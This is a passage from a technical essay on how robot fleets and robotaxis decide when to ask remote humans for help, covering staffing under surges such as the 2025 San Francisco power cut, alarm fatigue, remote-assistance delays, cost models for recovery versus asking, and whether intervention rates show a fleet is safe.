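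A lasting change, such as new lighting, is worse. Suppose it raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 35%, the rate FIPER's headline threshold produced on altered scenes. The flags would then create enough work to keep nearly 38 operators busy. With 12 on duty, about 32 of the 100 robots would be running at any moment, 12 would be getting help and 56 would be waiting for it. Conformal calibration doesn't protect against this, because its guarantee stops holding for the whole fleet at once.

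*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) estimates how many remote operators a fleet of driverless taxis needs when requests for help come in batches of different sizes. It uses mileage figures for New York taxis and disengagement reports from Cruise. For a fleet of 1,000 vehicles and the most extreme batch setting, its general conclusion is only that the fleet would need no more operators than vehicles, and possibly far fewer. This is still an improvement on a driver in every car, but falls far short of one operator for thousands of cars.

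### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and that the check had worked well in smaller power cuts.

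Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or recall them to their depots.

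Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo notes that the total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic or general congestion, so not every stop came from an unanswered request. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff, tow trucks or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

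That 96% doesn't measure how long the cars stood still beyond the first two minutes, and at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to disclose how long they had blocked traffic. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes some of the consequences. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

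The surge also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to KQED, a state law taking effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds. To meet that limit in an emergency, a company needs more hotline staff than an average day requires.

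Waymo's published figures don't fully explain the backlog. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had required a ten-second answer, the total would have been about 19 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 17 minutes. So the requests must have arrived very close together, taken much longer than usual to answer, come from many other situations as well, or reached only the agents qualified to answer them. Waymo may also have had fewer agents on duty in December than in February.

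Congestion probably made the surge worse. In the 100-robot example, a waiting robot raises no new flags, which limits how long the queue can get. On a road, a waiting car blocks other cars, and any Waymo cars among them may end up in confusing situations and send more requests. Waymo's filing reports that stationary cars added to congestion and that congestion caused more stops, but it doesn't measure either effect.

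### Planning for a surge

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic signals, and an alert warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. Reducing requests addresses the cause of the surge more directly than hiring does. But it also removes human checks in the conditions they were designed for, so it is safe only if the agents were nearly always confirming what the car would have done anyway. Waymo hasn't published how often an agent's answer changed a car's decision.

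Adding people quickly is harder. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said the company could increase remote assistance as demand rose, but another could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Motional takes about 60 days to train remote agents, so a company that wants help within minutes needs trained people already on call.

A company can also limit demand by running fewer vehicles. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Cutting the fleet reduces demand slowly once the cars are out. Waymo let passengers finish trips in progress, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and the city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had closed to new riders.

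A long queue also does less harm if the robots can wait somewhere safe. Aurora requires a truck to stay safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the motorway.

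## How well do people respond to flags?

Calculations of how many people a fleet needs are based on the assumption that those people will answer requests promptly and correctly. Their speed and accuracy depend partly on what share of the flags are real.

### Why most flags can be false

Alarm researchers call the share of flags that are real the positive predictive value, or PPV. Even with a good monitor, PPV falls as the robot becomes more reliable, because there are more successes to flag by mistake. If the monitor flags 90% of failures (d) and 5% of successes (f), the PPV is 49% when the robot fails in 5% of episodes, but only 15% when it fails in 1%. Reaching a PPV of 75% at the 1% failure rate, with d unchanged, would require reducing f to 0.3%.

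Engineers can reduce f by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more failures. In safety-related work they usually lower it instead. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events, and most of the alarms are false.

### Crying wolf

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

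Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, but answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The effect could be severe for a reliable robot. If its operators answered a random 15% of flags, they would respond to only about 14% of failures, even with a monitor that detects 90% of them.

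People do better when they can check an alarm, but checking takes time. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the other three each heard spoken alerts from a different automated aid. One aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but also raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials.

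| Aid | Share of alerts that were true | Response time after a true alert | Response time, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (no alerts) | (no alerts) | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.41 s | 0.42 s |
| Many false alarms | 56% | 1.69 s | 1.91 s |
| Many misses | 100% | 0.37 s | 0.88 s |

Students whose aid raised many false alarms were slower than students with no aid, and worse at telling failures from normal readings. They still heeded the alerts, reporting a failure after 93% of true ones and 35% of false ones. Dixon and colleagues think these students were double-checking the gauge before responding. The students' joystick control was also worse than that of the group with the perfect aid, even in trials without an alert, so the false alarms seem to have drawn their attention to the gauge throughout the task.

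An extra second hardly matters when a robot is in a safe stop, and this aid's 80% false-alarm rate is far higher than anyone would accept on a robot. But operators experience the share of flags that are real rather than the false-alarm rate, and that share was 56% for the students, slightly higher than the 49% in the robot example.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that an imperfect aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70%. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, including when it correctly stays silent. By that measure, a monitor with d = 90% and f = 5% is about 95% reliable, even on the robot where 85% of its flags are false. A monitor that never raised a flag would be 99% reliable on the same robot. Reliability above 70% is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will help the operators of a robot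 that rarely fails.

Professionals may cope with false alarms better than students. In a 2009 study, Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts about possible mid-air conflicts that American air traffic controllers received on the job. About 45% were false, almost the same share as in the student experiment. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert came.

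That result may not apply to robot fleets. A controller has been following the aircraft and can compare an alert with what they already know, whereas a remote operator who takes requests from a shared pool often sees the scene for the first time.

Newer driving experiments show that false alarms matter, but their results differ on how the number of false alarms matters. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received only true warnings moved over faster at the next warning than drivers who had received a false one. Two false alarms did no more harm than one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The same paper cites an experiment in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

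Showing operators how certain the monitor is may not solve the problem. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an automated aid gave people a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of how certain it was. The aid was about as accurate as the monitor in the robot example, but people gained little from it and worked with it less efficiently than pairs of people work with each other.

### How many alarms can one person handle?

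Refineries and chemical plants have had too many alarms for decades, and two widely used guides suggest limits for a single operator. The American standard ISA 18.2 rates about six alarms an hour as very likely to be acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. It classifies more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable.

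With 12 operators on duty in the earlier 100-robot example, each would receive about 23 requests an hour, nearly twice the ISA maximum. The comparison is loose, because a plant operator has to run the plant between alarms, while a remote operator may have no other work. But the limits are a reason to check whether operators can keep up that pace for a whole shift, which a queueing formula doesn't account for.

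*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* quotes the industry's definition of an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition "requiring a response". Many robot requests wouldn't meet this definition. Waymo's cars, for example, resolve most of theirs before an agent answers. If the robot can wait safely, waiting a few seconds before alerting anyone would remove some of these interruptions.

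### Taking over cold

An operator who receives a request has to work out where the robot is, what it was trying to do and what has gone wrong. By the time they answer, the scene may have changed. The network adds a further delay in each direction.

The delay matters more when the person drives the robot than when they give it advice, such as a suggested route or, for a robot arm, which of two similar objects to pick up. A robot receiving advice still controls its own movements and can keep reacting to its surroundings while it waits. A remote driver has to react to everything through the video link, so they respond to a slightly old picture and their commands reach the vehicle late.

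*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the network delays that companies disclosed in 2026.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | not given |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | not given |
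| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels 4 metres in that time. No research or federal standard sets a delay limit for remote advice, and the report argues that companies are in effect choosing their own.

When people advise cars remotely, network delay is probably a small part of the problem. If an answer takes five seconds, Waymo's typical round-trip delay within the United States accounts for 0.3 seconds of it. The rest is mostly the time a person needs to look and decide. A car at 30 mph would travel more than 60 metres in those five seconds, so cars have to be safe without the answer. Motional told Markey in a letter that its vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly during these interactions.

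Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose operators can drive a car remotely as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is already moving at 2 mph or less, and can drive it no faster than 10 mph. Delay matters most for this kind of control, since a car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in 300 ms, but Tesla disclosed no figures for its delay. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but according to its letter, staff had used it only in training.

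### The wrong answer about a school bus

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. A case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, none of them Waymo's, also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

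The car had stopped correctly and moved off after a wrong answer, so the handoff may have turned a success into a failure, though the car might have moved off anyway. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the software defect could cause cars to slow or stop for school buses and then pass them. In November 2026, the federal road-safety regulator began reviewing whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

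The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Markey's office asks whether the agent saw outdated images. Waymo's typical delay would hardly explain the mistake, since the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain it either.

A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It is harder for the car to reject an answer about what something means, because it requested help when it couldn't work that out itself. A wrong "no" put children at risk, whereas a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car. A company could require a second agent to confirm the riskier answer, though this would help less if both agents saw the same unclear picture.

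### Corrections that don't help

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of human corrections on simulated robot arms. Eight people who knew how to control robots remotely each supervised three tasks while the robot was still learning them. They watched two camera views and took over with a hand controller when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress.

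To grade the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how close each action brought the robot to success. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. In 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from finishing the task at the end than at the start.

Taking over midway also seems harder than doing the whole task. The researchers estimated that human actions during takeovers led to routes 3.16 times as long as the best available, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. These supervisors had been watching from the start, so an operator who hadn't been watching might do worse.

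These figures don't measure how often handoffs fail. A person may choose a different but valid grasp that the reference policy could underrate, and a robot sometimes has to back away before it can succeed. The supervisors also decided when to step in, usually after progress had stalled for a while, instead of responding to a monitor's flag. The corrections were still useful for training. Teegavarapu and colleagues developed a learning method that treats them as hints about what to try instead of examples to copy, and robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with the older methods the team tested.

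### If handoffs can fail

Estimates of what human help achieves often rely on a number chosen for convenience. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, criticises safety studies of process plants for assuming, without real justification, that operators fail to deal with one alarm in ten. Treating every handoff to a human as a success in a robot model is an even stronger assumption.

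As with automatic recovery, handoffs raise the success rate only if they save more episodes than they ruin. With a PPV of 49%, a handoff's chance of saving a failing episode has to be only slightly higher than its chance of ruining one that was going well. With a PPV of 15%, it has to be about 5.5 times as high.

Assuming handoffs always work can hide most of the remaining failures, even when handoffs do more good than harm. The table uses the robot that fails in 5% of episodes, with d = 90%, f = 5%, and illustrative values of g = 70% and h = 5%.

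| What people do | Failures per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts on flags | 50 |
| People answer every flag, and every handoff succeeds | 5 |
| People answer every flag, with g = 70% and h = 5% | 21 |
| People answer a random 49% of flags, with g = 70% and h = 5% | 36 |

In the third row, the robot fails about four times as often as the perfect-handoff model predicts. Of the 21 failures, the monitor missed five, 13 or 14 are failed rescues, and two or three are disruptions. Even a perfect detector, with no misses or false alarms, would leave 15 failures, because 30% of rescues would still fail. With the probability matching that Bliss and colleagues observed added in the fourth row, more than two thirds of the original failures remain.

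Failed handoffs also create more work. If each rescue attempt had a 70% chance of success and operators had to keep trying until they rescued every flagged failure, the workload in the 100-robot example would rise from 9.25 operators to about 11.2.

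## How should a robot choose between carrying on, recovering and asking?

Recovery routines and people both make mistakes, so neither is the right response to every flag. One way to choose is to estimate the cost of each option and take the cheapest. The estimate needs four quantities:

- q, the probability that the current episode will fail if the robot carries on
- L, the cost of a failure
- H, the cost of asking a person for help
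- R, the cost of running a recovery, which is mostly robot time

Suppose that a recovery rescues 30% of failing episodes and disrupts 2% of good ones, and that human help always succeeds. The expected costs are then

carry on: q × L

recover: R + L × [0.7 × q + 0.02 × (1 − q)]

ask: H.

The table measures costs in units of one request for help, so H = 1, and sets R at 0.2. The lowest-cost option in each row is in bold.

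| Cost of a failure (L) | Probability of failure (q) | Carry on | Recover | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | **0.20** | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.90 | **0.85** | 1.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.40 | 1.19 | **1.00** |
| 50 | 1% | **0.50** | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 10% | 5.00 | 4.60 | **1.00** |

If a failure costs twice as much as a request, the robot should carry on when q is below 37.5%, recover when q is between 37.5% and about 56%, and ask when q is higher. If a failure costs 50 times as much as a request, the robot should ask as soon as q passes 2%. Recovery is never the best choice in that case, because it disrupts 2% of good episodes, which alone costs about as much as a request. With these rates, recovery is not the best choice at any q once a failure costs more than six times as much as a request.

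The share of flags that are real gives a first estimate of q. In the earlier example of a robot that fails in 5% of episodes, 49% of flags were real, so the robot should recover after a flag if L = 2 and ask if L = 50. With the same monitor on a robot that fails in 1% of episodes, only 15% of flags are real, so that robot should ignore flags if L = 2 but still ask if L = 50.

The robot may also get a second chance to ask. If a later flag were certain to come in time for a person to help, trying a recovery first would cost at most 0.9, less than asking immediately. This is a good reason to try recovery first when failures cost little. But if L = 50, q = 50% and the second flag has a 10% chance of coming too late or not at all, recovering first costs about 2.3, more than twice as much as asking immediately.

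### If the person can fail too

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that help always succeeds. Suppose instead that people save 70% of failing episodes and ruin 5% of good ones, as in the earlier handoff example. Asking then costs H + L × [0.3 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q)].

If L = 2, asking is no longer better than recovery at any q, so the robot should recover whenever q is above 37.5%. If L = 50, it should carry on below 7.5%, recover up to about 10.7% and ask above that. Nearly all of this change comes from the good episodes that people ruin. If people still saved only 70% of failing episodes but never ruined a good one, the robot should ask above 2.9%, close to the original 2%.

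### What a conformal threshold leaves out

Conformal calibration caps the share of successful episodes that the monitor flags at a target α. It uses neither q nor any of the costs, so it doesn't determine whether the robot should carry on, recover or ask. An engineer who sets α at 5% gets the same threshold whether a failure wastes ten seconds or wrecks a machine.

The right threshold depends on how much more common a score is in failing episodes than in successful ones. Multiplying that ratio by p / (1 − p) gives the odds of failure, q / (1 − q). Working backwards from the cut-offs of 37.5% and 2% gives the ratio at which the robot should stop carrying on, again assuming that help always succeeds:

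| | Robot fails in 5% of episodes | Robot fails in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| L = 2 | 11 | 59 |
| L = 50 | 0.39 | 2.0 |

With a ratio of 0.39, the robot should ask even at some scores that are more common in successes than in failures. With a ratio of 59, it should act only on scores at least 59 times as common in failures as in successes, and a monitor may never produce one. This fits the finding by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues that monitors often never raised a flag when their thresholds were tuned for cost.

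An extension called conformal risk control limits an average loss instead of an error rate, so it can take costs into account. But its basic form requires a loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The total cost of acting on flags usually does both, because lowering the threshold reduces missed failures but increases disruptions. The method can keep one of these below a limit, but it doesn't find the best balance between them.

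A cap on false alarms is still the right choice when the number of staff is fixed. In the earlier 100-robot fleet, each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate takes up nearly all of one operator's time. A cap is also practical when failures are too rare to estimate q, since setting it requires data only from successful episodes. The cap doesn't limit requests caused by real failures, so staffing has to allow for those separately.

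### Asking when several plans are plausible

Conformal methods can also control how often the robot succeeds. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan. It deals with unclear instructions instead of failing movements. For example, someone may tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

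1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system removes every option below a minimum probability, which it has calibrated on scenarios with known answers (typically 400 of them).
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

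In one test of KnowNo, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that the instructions only partly revealed. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps, while a simpler method that used the model's uncorrected probabilities had to ask at 72% of steps to get equally accurate plans. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced the need for help by 10% to 24%. It still asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, so a person had to be available almost all the time.

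The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the plan. In a kitchen test, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. KnowNo also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The robot asks whenever two options remain, whether the wrong one would start a fire or put a block on the wrong side of a bowl.

### Fewer interruptions and a fixed budget

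The cost of help, H, includes the interruption as well as the help itself. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the total burden as

delay per switch × number of switches + number of human actions,

where a switch is any change of control between robot and human, in either direction.

An older method, SafeDAgger, gives control to a person when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's. It returns control to the robot as soon as the prediction improves, so control can pass back and forth many times. LazyDAgger returns control only when the robot's proposed action is very close to what the person is actually doing.

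Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. Over ten trials each, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times and SafeDAgger twice. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. If each switch takes as long as ten actions, the total burden is equivalent to 253 actions for LazyDAgger and 564 for SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger has the lower burden only if a switch takes less than about 0.28 times as long as an action. Ending a handoff too early can therefore take more of the person's time than letting them continue for a few more steps.

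*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the user set a target for the share of time steps at which the robot asks for help, such as 1%. The system scores how unfamiliar each situation is and how likely the robot is to fail, and sets a threshold for each score that 1% of the situations the robot has already visited would exceed. The robot asks if either score is above its threshold, so it can ask more often than the target. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, unfamiliar situations triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risky ones at 0.79%, or nearly 2% together.

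Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots doing this task. When no robot needed them, they played a card-matching game, which stood in for other work. With a fourth method, HG-DAgger, they watched the robots continuously and decided for themselves when to step in.

| Method | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | (no card game) |
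| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, even compared with people who gave the robots their full attention. On a real surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and all 15 with help. HG-DAgger came close on that task, succeeding in 10 trials alone and all 15 with help.

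Comparing costs is still necessary under a budget. If people can't answer every request, they should answer the ones where help prevents the most expected loss. H also rises when operators are busy, because the robot has to wait. If waiting doubles H to 2, the robot in the first example should never ask when L = 2, and should ask only above 4% when L = 50.

### Which robot gets the next free person?

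In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict which robot an operator would choose to control. The model learned from the operator's choices among four robots, few enough for a person to follow at once, and then chose for a fleet of 12. In a 12-person study, participants did significantly better with the model's help than without it.

In a simulation, an artificial operator always chose the robot that would gain most from human control. The model matched the operator's choice 79% of the time. A simpler model matched it only 32% of the time, because it treated every robot the operator had passed over as needing no help. An operator who can help only one robot often leaves others in trouble, so records of past interventions don't directly show which robots needed help.

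Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the problem to several people and many robots. They score a fleet by its return on human effort:

(people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1. The best method tested first helps robots that can't continue without a reset, then those in unfamiliar situations, and then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that people can spend their time teaching the others.

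Simulated tests of the method used 100 robots, some walking and some turning a cube in an artificial hand, with ten trained programs in place of human supervisors. The method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. The advantage was small in a physical test where two people supervised four arms pushing blocks. The method assumes that people understand each robot's situation immediately and lose no time switching between robots, although LazyDAgger was mainly meant to address the delay in switching.

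The measure can also rank the worse fleet higher. Suppose one fleet completes 1,000 tasks with nine hours of human help, and another of the same size and staffing completes 600 with two hours. If time is in hours, the second fleet's return is twice as high. But the first fleet completes 400 more tasks with seven more hours of help, or about one minute per extra task. If a completed task is worth more than a minute of someone's time, the first fleet is better. The measure also leaves out damage, unless the engineers subtract it from the reward.

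Another likely cause of the small advantage in the physical test is that two people may push a block in different but equally good ways, and a robot that has learned from both can appear uncertain when it needs no help. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) used a policy that can represent several good actions at once, and a measure that doesn't count a choice between them as uncertainty. In a similar physical test, its return on human effort was 4.5 times that of the alternatives, but the policy takes much more computation to train and run.

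### Learning when help is useful

The methods above mostly ask when the robot is uncertain or likely to fail. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to consider whether asking would do any good. The robot explores unfamiliar places and can ask a remote operator to set a point for it to head towards. They trained the system on records of 134 simulated missions, with a reward that puts a price on each request:

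- A request that leads to help and then to progress earns between 6 and 11 points.
- A request that leads to help but no progress loses 1 point.
- If nobody responds, the request loses 1 point if the robot makes progress anyway and earns 1 if it stays stuck.

Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected. The robot never asked for help in one session, followed a fixed rule in another (such as asking after 12 seconds with almost no movement), and used the learned system in the third.

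| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system asked 37% less often than the fixed rule, and the robot explored 14% more area. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 simulated moments with and without help to check that the help itself made a difference. The robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with help.

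Most participants were novices, and the study covered only one kind of task. The reward also wasn't based on measured costs. A useful request earns at least six times as many points as a useless one loses, so asking can raise the system's total reward even when most requests are useless. A company with expensive operators would want a different ratio and would have to retrain the system to use it.

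### Help as training data

A correction can also prevent later failures if engineers use it to train the policy. If that benefit is worth V, the net cost of asking is H − V.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, an early system of this kind. A person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. The next round of training gives more weight to the person's corrections and less to the robot's actions just before each takeover, because those actions probably led to the problem. Success rates were 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than with the best earlier methods. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a later version for fleets that adds a runtime monitor. This version works best on slow tasks, where a remote operator can easily correct a mistake.

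In *ARMADA* (2025), another system that combines failure detection with learning, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of testing, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA needed more interventions than Sirius at first, partly because it often rewinds the robot, so it had more room to improve.

The most practical results come from Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which trained a policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections. A second network estimates how far the robot is from finishing, and the policy learns to prefer actions that bring it closer than expected. After the model learned from practice on the robot, its throughput (tasks completed successfully per hour) more than doubled for making espresso and for folding varied laundry. Failures fell by about half.

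It is hard to tell how much of this came from human help. In box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Throughput dropped after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts and no corrections, and throughput still rose by 50%. In a stricter T-shirt test, also without corrections, the robot reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts. Amin and colleagues think corrections are mainly useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They don't expect corrections to make the robot faster, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts vary in how well they do it.

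The value of a correction depends heavily on how long engineers keep the improved policy. Suppose 1,000 corrections reduce the failure rate from 5% to 4%, and each failure costs as much as two requests. Over the next 100,000 episodes, the corrections prevent 1,000 failures, so each correction is worth two requests. If engineers replace the policy after 10,000 episodes and the new one doesn't learn from the old corrections, each correction is worth only 0.2 requests. Even 0.2 lowers the cost of asking from 1 to 0.8, so the robot in the first example should ask when q is above 41% instead of 56%. These values are averages, and a correction to an episode that was already going well would probably improve the policy very little.

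### When the policy changes

Each round of training changes the policy and may make the old threshold unsuitable, which is a serious objection to any carefully tuned rule. If training reduces failures from 5% of episodes to 1%, a robot whose failures have minor consequences should ignore flags that it was right to act on before.

The cut-offs for q depend on the costs and on how well recovery and human help work. If those stay about the same after an update, engineers can keep the cut-offs and only need to find out which monitor scores now correspond to which values of q. A budget like ThriftyDAgger's is even easier to reset, because this only requires data on which situations the robot visits, not on how the episodes ended. But resetting it after every update keeps the number of requests roughly constant, even if the robot has improved and needs less help.

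Re-estimating q requires leaving some flags unanswered to see how the episodes end. At the rates in the 5% example, collecting 100 flags takes about 1,080 episodes. A fleet of 100 robots completes that many in 22 minutes, but a single robot needs 36 hours, so frequent updates are harder for small fleets.

Ignoring flags also does harm. If L = 2, ignoring 100 flags instead of recovering is as bad as making about seven extra requests. If L = 50, ignoring 100 flags instead of asking is as bad as making about 2,330 extra requests, so engineers would need to test the new policy in simulation or somewhere failures do little damage.

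The choice after a flag is less sensitive to q when failures cause large losses. With L = 50 and reliable help, the robot should ask for help whether 49% or only 15% of flags are real, since both are far above the 2% threshold. The greater danger is in episodes without a flag. If the robot fails in 5% of episodes, about 0.6% of its unflagged episodes fail, so it should carry on. If a bad update raised the failure rate to 20% and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, 2.6% of unflagged episodes would fail. The robot should then ask for help in every episode until engineers have fixed the policy.

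## Does a low intervention rate show that a fleet is safe?

The intervention rate is the number of times people step in per episode, hour or mile. A company can collect it on a working fleet without extra testing. A low rate can mean that the robots rarely go wrong, but it can also mean that the monitor misses most of their failures, because people step in only when something prompts them to.

Suppose that every flag goes to a person and that nobody steps in without one. The intervention rate is then

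I = p × d + (1 − p) × f,

and the share of all episodes that fail without a flag is p × (1 − d). The two fleets in the table have the same intervention rate.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prevalence (p) | 2% | 5% |
| Detection rate (d) | 95% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Intervention rate (I) | 3% | 3% |
| Share of flags that are real | 63% | 83% |
| Missed failures, as a share of all episodes | 0.1% | 2.5% |

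Over 100,000 episodes, people step in about 3,000 times in each fleet. Fleet A's monitor misses 100 failures and fleet B's misses 2,500. Both monitors easily meet a 5% limit on false alarms, so the usual conformal guarantee doesn't distinguish them either. Operators would wrongly find fleet B's monitor more trustworthy, because a larger share of its flags are correct.

### What the rate can and can't rule out

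Suppose engineers know only that the false-alarm rate is at most α. For a given p, interventions are most frequent when the monitor catches every failure and raises as many false alarms as the limit allows. I therefore can't be higher than p + (1 − p) × α, which gives a minimum for failure prevalence:

p ≥ (I − α) / (1 − α).

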